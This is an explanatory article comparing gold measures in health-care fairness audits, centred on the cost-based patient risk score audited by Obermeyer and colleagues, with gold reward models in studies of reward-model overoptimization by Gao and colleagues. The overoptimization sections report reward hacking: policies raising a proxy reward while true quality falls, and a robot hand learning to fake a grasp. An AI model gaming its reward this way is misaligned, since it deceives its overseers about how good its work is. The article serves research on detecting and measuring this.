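# Gold measures in fairness audits and in studies of reward-model overoptimization

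## What is a gold measure, and what is it compared with?

A gold measure is a number that researchers use to test a more convenient number they trust less. In a fairness audit, for example, researchers might take a score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care and check whether Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill. In a study of reward-model overoptimization, researchers train a chatbot to score highly on a model that imitates human raters, while tracking a second, more trusted score that the training does not optimize.

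The word "gold" comes from the chatbot work, where *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls its trusted score a "gold-standard" reward model. Auditors of hospital software use a similar measure under another name. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a manual for health care organizations, tells readers to write down an algorithm's "ideal target" and then look for variables that measure it. In both cases the measure has errors of its own and is gold only relative to the score under test.

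### Four levels

The ideal target is what the people using a system actually want. For the hospital program, Obermeyer and colleagues describe it as health care needs for which extra help can make a difference, or "health need" for short. No dataset records health need directly. Similarly, lenders have records of income rather than creditworthiness, and courts have records of arrests and convictions rather than criminality. For a chatbot, the ideal target is a good answer, which no dataset records directly either.

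A gold measure is the measurement a study treats as the truth. The hospital auditors counted each patient's active chronic conditions. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model's ratings because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much.

The next level down is the training label, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. In the hospital case, it is a patient's medical costs over the next year. In the chatbot case, it is a preference label, a record of which of two answers a rater picked. The learned score is the trained model's output for a new case, either a predicted cost or a rating for an answer that no rater has seen.

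| Level | Patient risk score | Chatbot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal target | Health need | A good answer |
| Gold measure | Number of active chronic conditions | Gold reward |
| Training label | Medical costs over the next year | Preference label |
| Learned score | Predicted cost | Proxy reward |

The top two rows are the easiest to confuse, since researchers who have a gold measure tend to write as if it were the ideal target. Obermeyer and colleagues are careful about this. Chronic illnesses are diagnosed only in patients who show up at a clinic, so the illness count misses some of the people with the worst access to care. To address this, the researchers repeated the comparison with laboratory values and blood pressure, and again found Black patients sicker at most levels of the score on most of these measures. The target itself is also loosely defined. Their manual lists it as both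 health needs and benefit from the program, but a patient may be very ill in a way that extra appointments don't help. An illness count gives information about need but almost none about benefit.

In their study of reward-model overoptimization, Gao and colleagues note that raters sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They say this gap between labels and human intent is the main thing their experiment leaves out.

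Social scientists divide the ladder a little differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, distinguishes a background concept, a systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the resulting measurements. In the hospital example, the background concept would be the loose everyday idea of needing care, and the systematized concept would be an explicit definition that two auditors could both work from. The rule for counting illnesses is an instrument, and the count is a measurement. The table's "ideal target" covers both concepts. The finer division is useful when two people disagree about a gold measure, because they may be disagreeing about the definition.

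Sometimes there are no data for the gold measure. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used records of 25,918 felony arrest cases from one large US county. The records showed who was later rearrested but not who had committed another crime, so the researchers had to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions.

### Risk scores and calibration

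A risk score is an estimate of how likely a future event is for a person, or how large it will be. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the usual users are doctors choosing treatments, banks deciding on loans, colleges worried about students who will not finish, and judges deciding whom to detain before trial. To build a risk score, developers collect records of past cases whose outcomes are known, fit a model that predicts the outcome from earlier information, and run the model on new people. In the hospital program, staff fast-track patients with the top few percent of scores into extra care and screen out those with the lowest scores.

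Calibration across groups is the test that auditors apply to such a score. It requires that people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. With S for the score and Y for the outcome, the condition is that for every value s

E[Y | S = s, group A] = E[Y | S = s, group B]

where E[ ] means the average. (Statisticians often ask for more, namely that people with a predicted cost of $8,000 really do cost $8,000 on average. The comparison between groups does not need that.)

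The result of the test depends on which measure is used as Y. In an invented example, 100 White and 100 Black patients all have a predicted cost of $8,000, and a year later actual costs average $8,000 in each group. The score passes with cost as Y. But if the White patients average three active chronic conditions and the Black patients average four, the same scores fail with the number of conditions as Y.

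Obermeyer and colleagues report this pattern from their audit. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups. But Black patients face more barriers to getting care and so have lower bills at a given level of illness, which means a Black patient is usually sicker than a White patient with equal bills. A developer who checked the algorithm only against its training label could not have found this problem and would have been reassured. The manual calls it "label choice bias".

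The manual contrasts it with the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Blood oxygen is the right thing to measure, but the device measures it less accurately in Black patients. In this case, the ordinary accuracy check finds the fault when run separately for each group.

Neither check requires access to the model's internals. According to Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an auditor needs the scores and some data on the outcome that matters, and can then draw a graph or run a regression. The outcome data is harder to get than the scores.

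Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if a label equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the person, giving the model more information generally improves its predictions of both the label and the true outcome. They use "label bias" only for systematic error, where the gap between the label and the truth depends on something else about the person, such as how heavily police patrol their neighborhood.

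### Reward models

Most people can read two answers and say which is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such comparisons to train a model in three steps.

In the first method, a rater compares two answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt and picks one. The record contains only the choice, not how close it was or why the rater made it.

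Next, developers fit a reward model to a large pile of these choices. Gao and colleagues start from an ordinary language model and add an output that gives a single number, r, for each answer. The usual recipe treats the gap between two ratings as a prediction about the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal ratings, the rater is expected to choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, the rater is expected to choose A about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the model until these percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's ratings so that the chatbot's answers before optimization average zero.

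Developers then optimize the chatbot's answers against the reward model, which can rate any number of new answers without human help. One method, best-of-n, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating. Another, reinforcement learning, gradually changes the chatbot itself so that highly rated answers become more probable. Developers have trained summarizers, question-answering systems and general assistants against such reward models.

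This last step raises a rating called the proxy reward. Some experiments also have a gold reward, a separate rating of the same answers that researchers track but do not optimize. The two rewards usually rise together for a while. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the proxy reward further leaves the gold reward flat or makes it fall.

Gao and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. They trace its usual wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas behind it to Donald Campbell in 1969 and Charles Goodhart in 1975. The adage doesn't specify how much optimization is too much, which is a large part of the reason for running experiments.

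The two columns of the table differ in where the labels came from. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model also produced the preference labels, by marking whichever answer it rated higher as the preferred one. In the hospital, the label (the patient's bills) and the gold measure (the patient's illness count) came from different facts about the patient, so they could differ.

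### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" means different things in the two literatures. In fairness work it usually means the training label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe algorithms that predict "mismeasured proxy variables", which in their case is the billed cost. In overoptimization work the proxy is the reward model learned from the labels, so its counterpart in the hospital example is the predicted cost.

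So "the proxy is flawed" can mean two different things. A fairness auditor means that the records measure the wrong thing, however well the model predicts them. In a paper on overoptimization, it means that the reward model is a poor copy of whatever produced the labels, though the labels themselves may be faultless.

"Proxy" is used even more loosely than this. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* also uses the word for its gold measures, the variables it recommends as stand-ins for the ideal target. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the proxy is a reward function that the researchers misspecified on purpose, for instance by giving commute time and acceleration the wrong relative weights in a traffic simulation. It need not involve a learned model of human judgment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the word for an objective that omits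 some of what the designers care about. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective.

The ambiguity can get into the mathematics. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls the reward model an imperfect proxy on the ground that developers estimate it from finite preference data. It then writes the reward as

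r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer truly is, s is a spurious feature, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. But it defines s as something that is "rewarded in the preference data". If raters themselves favor the spurious feature, then the amount of data is not the problem, and a larger sample of the same raters would teach the model to reward s more reliably. The stated reason is a fault in the learned score, while the formula describes a fault in the label. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) runs the same two levels together when it describes models that learn to please "the reward model or human evaluators" instead of pursuing the true goal.

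"Proxy label" for the recorded quantity and "proxy reward" for the learned score keep the two apart at the cost of one extra word.

### Rewarding A, hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's title echoes Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 management article about people in organizations. In an updated reprint, Kerr (1995) wrote that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer changed "rewarding" to "predicting", which suits a cost model that ranks patients, because the mismatch does harm even if no one is trying to raise a score. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, apply the phrase to recommender systems, which "predict one thing while hoping for another".

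Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, also cite Kerr, though the citations seem to come mostly from one group. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, quotes Kerr's title with approval and treats the employer's problem as related to its own. It adds that employees bring their own desires to the job, whereas a machine's misalignment comes entirely from the designer's failure to convey the right reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also cite Kerr, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote all three papers. Outside that group, *Law Informs Code* (2022), a legal article, calls Kerr's paper a classic on reward misspecification and applies it to AI agents.

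Gao and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose toy models produce curves very similar to those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr's article, which Gao and colleagues do not, and "Measurement and Fairness", a paper by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach from the fairness literature.

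## How did an audit compare health care spending with illness?

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to select patients for a care management program. The program gives people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programs are expensive and have few places. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar scores to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

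Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm this closely. The researchers had its inputs, its training label, its scores and the patients' later medical records. They had no contact with the maker until they finished the analysis.

### The patients and the score

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all enrolled between 2013 and 2015 in contracts that made the hospital partly responsible for their costs. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the data cover 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. The researchers classified patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also reported another race or ethnicity, and as White only if they reported no other. All the patients were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, and their average age was 51.

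The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the past year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw some further information and considered whether the program would help.

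This design assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Who benefits is a causal question about what would happen to each patient with and without the program. The assumption replaces that question with the much easier problem of predicting which patients have the greatest needs. The audit makes the same assumption as the hospital.

### One test with two outcomes

There are several mathematical definitions of a fair score, and a score generally can't satisfy them all. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration across groups because it fits the way the hospital used the score. The hospital treats patients with the same score the same way, so they ought to be alike in whatever need the program is meant to address.

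The algorithm passed the audit's test when the outcome was cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, a difference of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of 4%.

The algorithm failed when the audit used illness as the outcome. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification begins, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

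At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, that was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Tests for kidney failure, anemia and cholesterol showed gaps in the same direction.

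The score helps decide who enrolls in the program, so these comparisons could have been misleading if the program had improved enrollees' health. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on health within the year.

### Why accuracy checks miss the fault

The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was $1,144, so differences in which illnesses people had accounted for over a third of the $1,801.

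Black patients also had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or getting time off from work or child care. They also point to patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treat patients. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

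A little algebra shows why a better model wouldn't help. Suppose, as a simplification, that each chronic condition adds b dollars to a patient's yearly bills, and that Black patients' bills are d dollars lower at any given number of conditions. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives a Black patient and a White patient the same score when

b × H(Black) − d = b × H(White)

where H is the number of chronic conditions. It follows that

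H(Black) − H(White) = d / b

The ratio d / b does not depend on the quality of the model. More claims data or a larger model would therefore bring the score closer to actual cost without changing the difference in illness.

Testing the model on new patients doesn't reveal the problem either, because the Black patients among them have low bills for the same reasons as those in the training data. The industry's comparisons had the same flaw. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it graded them on how well they predicted cost.

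Several other quick checks would also have reassured a reviewer. Black patients were overrepresented above the 97th percentile, making up 17.7% of that group compared with 11.9% of the sample. Their average spending was higher than that of White patients, at $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. The algorithm also did not use race.

### The swap simulation

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap in illness to measure how the gap affected places in the program. The simulation swaps a White patient above a cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeats this until the Black and White patients at the margin are equally ill. For example, a Black patient with five chronic conditions would take the place of a White patient with two. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raise the Black share of the patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

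That figure is the best known from the study, but it is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation uses illness counts from the year the algorithm is trying to predict, which nobody has in advance. It also makes swaps in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff is never moved above it. The figure is more useful as a measure of how far the original ranking departs from equal treatment at the margin.

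### Three labels

For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models, each on a random two thirds of the hospital's data, and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

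The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model. Its middle columns give these patients' share of total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

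Each model is best at finding whatever it learned to predict, but none is bad at finding the other things. By those columns alone, all three labels look defensible. The racial makeup of the top group, however, nearly doubles between the first row and the last. (The right baseline is 14.1% and not the 17.7% of the commercial product, which the maker had trained on national data.)

Obermeyer and colleagues call the maker's choice of the cost label reasonable, because the program exists partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. But they also note that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It works mainly by preventing crises that end in the hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead. That change,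 which requires no view about fairness, raises the figure in the table from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the total rise.

### Did doctors correct the score?

The hospital didn't enroll people by score alone, so doctors might have noticed sicker patients and enrolled them despite their lower scores. The researchers could check this because they knew who had joined.

Of the patients in the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%, and ignoring the original score and ranking everyone by predicted conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

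Doctors therefore corrected very little, though the data can't show how much of this was their own judgment. Enrollment also depended on administrative rules about things like which clinic a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

### The maker's replication

After finishing the audit, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. This figure is a total across the dataset, not a gap per person, so it depends on how many Black patients were included.

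The researchers and the maker then tried a different label and kept the rest of the system the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The new label was an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. Including cost probably explains part of the remaining 16%, and we can't tell from the result what a label based only on health would have achieved at national scale. The evaluation also favored the new label, because a score trained partly on health will tend to look better on a count of health conditions, whether or not it is better at finding the people the program would help.

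### A recipe for other audits

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, turns the study into a procedure that a hospital or insurer can follow with its own data. It starts with an inventory of the algorithms in use, because many organizations don't have one. The audit of each algorithm then goes roughly as follows.

1. Ask what decision the score informs, and write down the ideal target for that decision. Then find out what the model actually predicts. This can take some digging. In the playbook's example, the staff call their tool a "risk engine", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts cost.
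2. Choose the groups to compare, and look for variables in the data that come closer to the ideal target than the training label does. If the data lack race, statistical methods can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though these are more reliable for groups than for individuals.
3. Rank patients by score and divide them into percentiles or tenths. Plot the average of the gold measure in each band, with a separate line for each group and 95% confidence intervals. If the lines are apart, patients with equal scores have unequal needs. If the graph is hard to read, run a statistical test at the cutoff that the organization uses.
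4. Repeat the plot with other gold measures, such as laboratory results, keeping the scores the same.
5. Retrain the model with the gold measure as its label, then draw the plot again with the new scores.

The playbook also includes ordinary accuracy checks and a comparison of the training data's makeup with that of the organization's own patients, but it warns that such checks cannot reveal a badly chosen label.

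Once a model is retrained with the illness count as its label, the count is no longer an independent test of the new score. The playbook doesn't discuss this problem. An auditor should keep at least one measure, such as blood pressure, out of the training and use it for the final plot.

Sometimes the data contain no suitable label. One of the team's partners wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had an HbA1c test. A model trained on everyone would have treated the untested patients as healthy, so the partner trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score the others, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. If better data aren't available and no other fix works, the playbook advises stopping use of the algorithm.

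### Later audits

The same group reports that it has since repeated its first study in other settings. It has also audited the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to decide which patients to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgment of how urgent a case is with a guess at how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, so it may be a biased measure of urgency.

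No single column in the records measures urgency, so the group asked emergency physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would never want to miss. Other staff translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes. Because missing an emergency does more harm than giving someone an unnecessary quick assessment, the auditors looked mainly at how often the index missed a critical condition. They found that it caught these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, though the playbook gives no figures.

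Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the cost case with a more automated method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and the same three labels. For each label, they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of high-risk patients, and estimated how much data the network needed to do this well for each race. A large difference suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients in the two groups.

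With total costs as the label, the difference was 0.47 on the method's scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). With chronic conditions as the label, it was indistinguishable from zero. The method needs few patients and is a partial exception to the playbook's claim that no basic check can reveal a badly chosen label, but someone still has to propose the better label. It also measures how similar the selected patients are, not how much they need care, so two groups could be equally easy to model and still not be the patients who would benefit most.

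### What happened to the product?

The 2019 article doesn't name the algorithm, but others soon identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Shortly after publication, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

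In its reply, UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but testing it against cost could not have revealed the fault. The company added that the score was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, similarly asked whether the trouble was the tool or the way one medical center had used it.

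Burghard's question is somewhat persuasive. A cost model is a good tool for forecasting a budget, and the fault appears only when someone uses it to find sick people. The appeal to doctors is less persuasive, because the hospital's actual enrollment differed little from a random draw among patients with similar scores.

It is unclear whether the improved version ever reached customers. Ziad Obermeyer testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 that he had worked with the company without pay to rebuild the algorithm, but did not know whether it was selling the new version or the original. Many private companies, government programs and academic groups had built similar cost predictors, and he said that none of the companies had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he said that many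 of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He also said that many developers describe a cost predictor as a measure of health risk or health need, which makes the first step of an audit harder.

At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, made a rough guess that 100 million patients were still affected. Obermeyer replied that he had seen no evidence of the tools going out of use, but he did not endorse the number.

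### US rules in 2026

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the federal rule that applies most directly to such tools. It did so under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explains the rule's requirements in its letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). Since July 2024, hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.

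The focus on inputs works well for an older kidney function formula that gave different results depending on whether a doctor entered "Black" or "non-Black". It works less well for the cost algorithm, which the duty would seem to cover because it used age and sex, but which had no race input. One test the office suggests is checking whether a tool's output changes with its measurement of race, and an algorithm that never receives race passes automatically. The office also mentions auditing tools in real-world use as one way to reduce risk. A hospital could do this by plotting scores against illness, but the rule doesn't require it.

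The rule has survived so far, though its enforcement is in some doubt. In 2025 the American College of Radiology warned that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganized itself, which made its intentions harder to judge. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision support tools. In June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability.

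A separate change, a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, may matter more. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the rule ends the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one group more, regardless of intent. This legal term naturally describes a cost model that excludes race but still ranks Black patients too low. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the rule could weaken it too, though how much is uncertain.

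Obermeyer and colleagues had used the same legal idea in their playbook. They compared a badly chosen label to the minimum height and weight that a prison system required of its guards as a proxy for strength. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that the requirement discriminated against women, because the prisons could have tested strength directly.

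## How do experiments with gold reward models measure overoptimization?

The hospital audit compared a finished score with a gold measure, but a reward model needs repeated checks because the answers it rates change as a chatbot trains against it. It may rate the first answers accurately and later ones inaccurately. Gao and colleagues recorded the proxy reward and the gold reward at many points during optimization and plotted both against how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. Many later studies follow their design.

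### A reward model in place of raters

The researchers used the same setting as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot built on GPT-3. The prompts were written instructions for many kinds of language task. For the gold reward, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the same project.

1. A language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The gold reward model labels one answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10,000 of them for testing.
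3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than chance, and the researchers left them out.)
4. The researchers optimize the language model's answers against the proxy and record both rewards along the way.

Human raters would have cost too much because the experiment needs so many measurements. Each point on a curve needs a separate estimate of answer quality, and neighboring points differ only slightly, so the estimates must be precise. For example, measuring a 50% preference rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 human judgments, so ten curves with twenty points each would take half a million. A gold reward model can supply the same number of ratings for the cost of some computing time.

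The substitution also makes the proxy's training labels perfectly consistent, because the answer with the higher gold reward always wins, however small the margin. The researchers also tried random labels, in which the lower-rated answer sometimes wins, but the results were noisier. Since the gold reward model produced the labels, any gap between the two rewards is learning error, and the design leaves out label error.

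### KL divergence and best-of-n

To plot the two rewards, the researchers needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place. They used the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the optimized model from the initial one. For a given prompt,

KL = average of log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) ) over answers y from the new model

where P_new(y) and P_old(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the two models. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the models are identical, the KL divergence is zero. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave once in 1,000 tries, it is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

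Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change how likely each answer is to come out, so it has a KL divergence too. This depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all the answers the model might give by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the model's answers that rank below a given one. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n × u^(n−1), and this is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. (The derivation assumes that no two answers tie.)

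The KL divergence between best-of-n and the initial model grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises it only from about 6 nats to 10.

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a natural scale for a theoretical reason. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the largest average gain in a reward that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2 × KL), which is proportional to d. For other distributions, the exact expression is more complicated.

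### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is zero for the initial model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold reward rises, and b determines how soon it starts to fall.

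For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Its height there is a²/(4b), and it is back to zero at d = a/b. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For example, with the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. The table shows the gold reward for several values of n.

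| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example the peak is at about 1,400 answers per prompt, but most of the gain comes from the first ten. The loss from sampling past the peak is small at any practical n, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

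For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b times that distance. The decline after the peak is more gradual relative to the peak's distance. At twice that distance, the reinforcement learning curve keeps 61% of its peak gain, while the best-of-n curve has lost all of its gain. But reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point, because each training step builds on the last. With no penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

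The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. This test is weaker because they had not fixed the form of the curve before seeing the later data.

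Both formulas describe the data and do not follow from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly linearly with d. They also advise caution about extrapolating to models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

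The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. Rating the pothole above the sponge looks like a mistake by the gold reward model, whose ratings the experiment treats as the truth.

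KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more of it to reach the same gold reward, and far more before overoptimization set in. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found a large difference in efficiency. In their tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every KL divergence, while two kinds of reinforcement learning fell well short. However, they measured the same reward that they optimized, so their result shows how efficiently each method raises a score, but not whether the score is right.

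### What moves the peak?

Larger proxies allowed more optimization and gave a higher peak. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold *a* constant across proxies and let only *b* shrink as the proxy grew. A developer who has measured a few small proxies could therefore estimate the peak for a larger one.

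Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold reward model's choices. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons raised the gold reward no more than training on them once, but training once on 8,000 raised it substantially, so the proxies needed new comparisons. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do much better than chance. The researchers note that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this setup.

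A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is easy to measure, and Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it indicates how much optimization the proxy can withstand. Proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold rewards, whether the accuracy came from size or from data. Later results are less encouraging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes work on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a rating. These beat simpler ones on held-out tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy (the model being optimized) trained against them.

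The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

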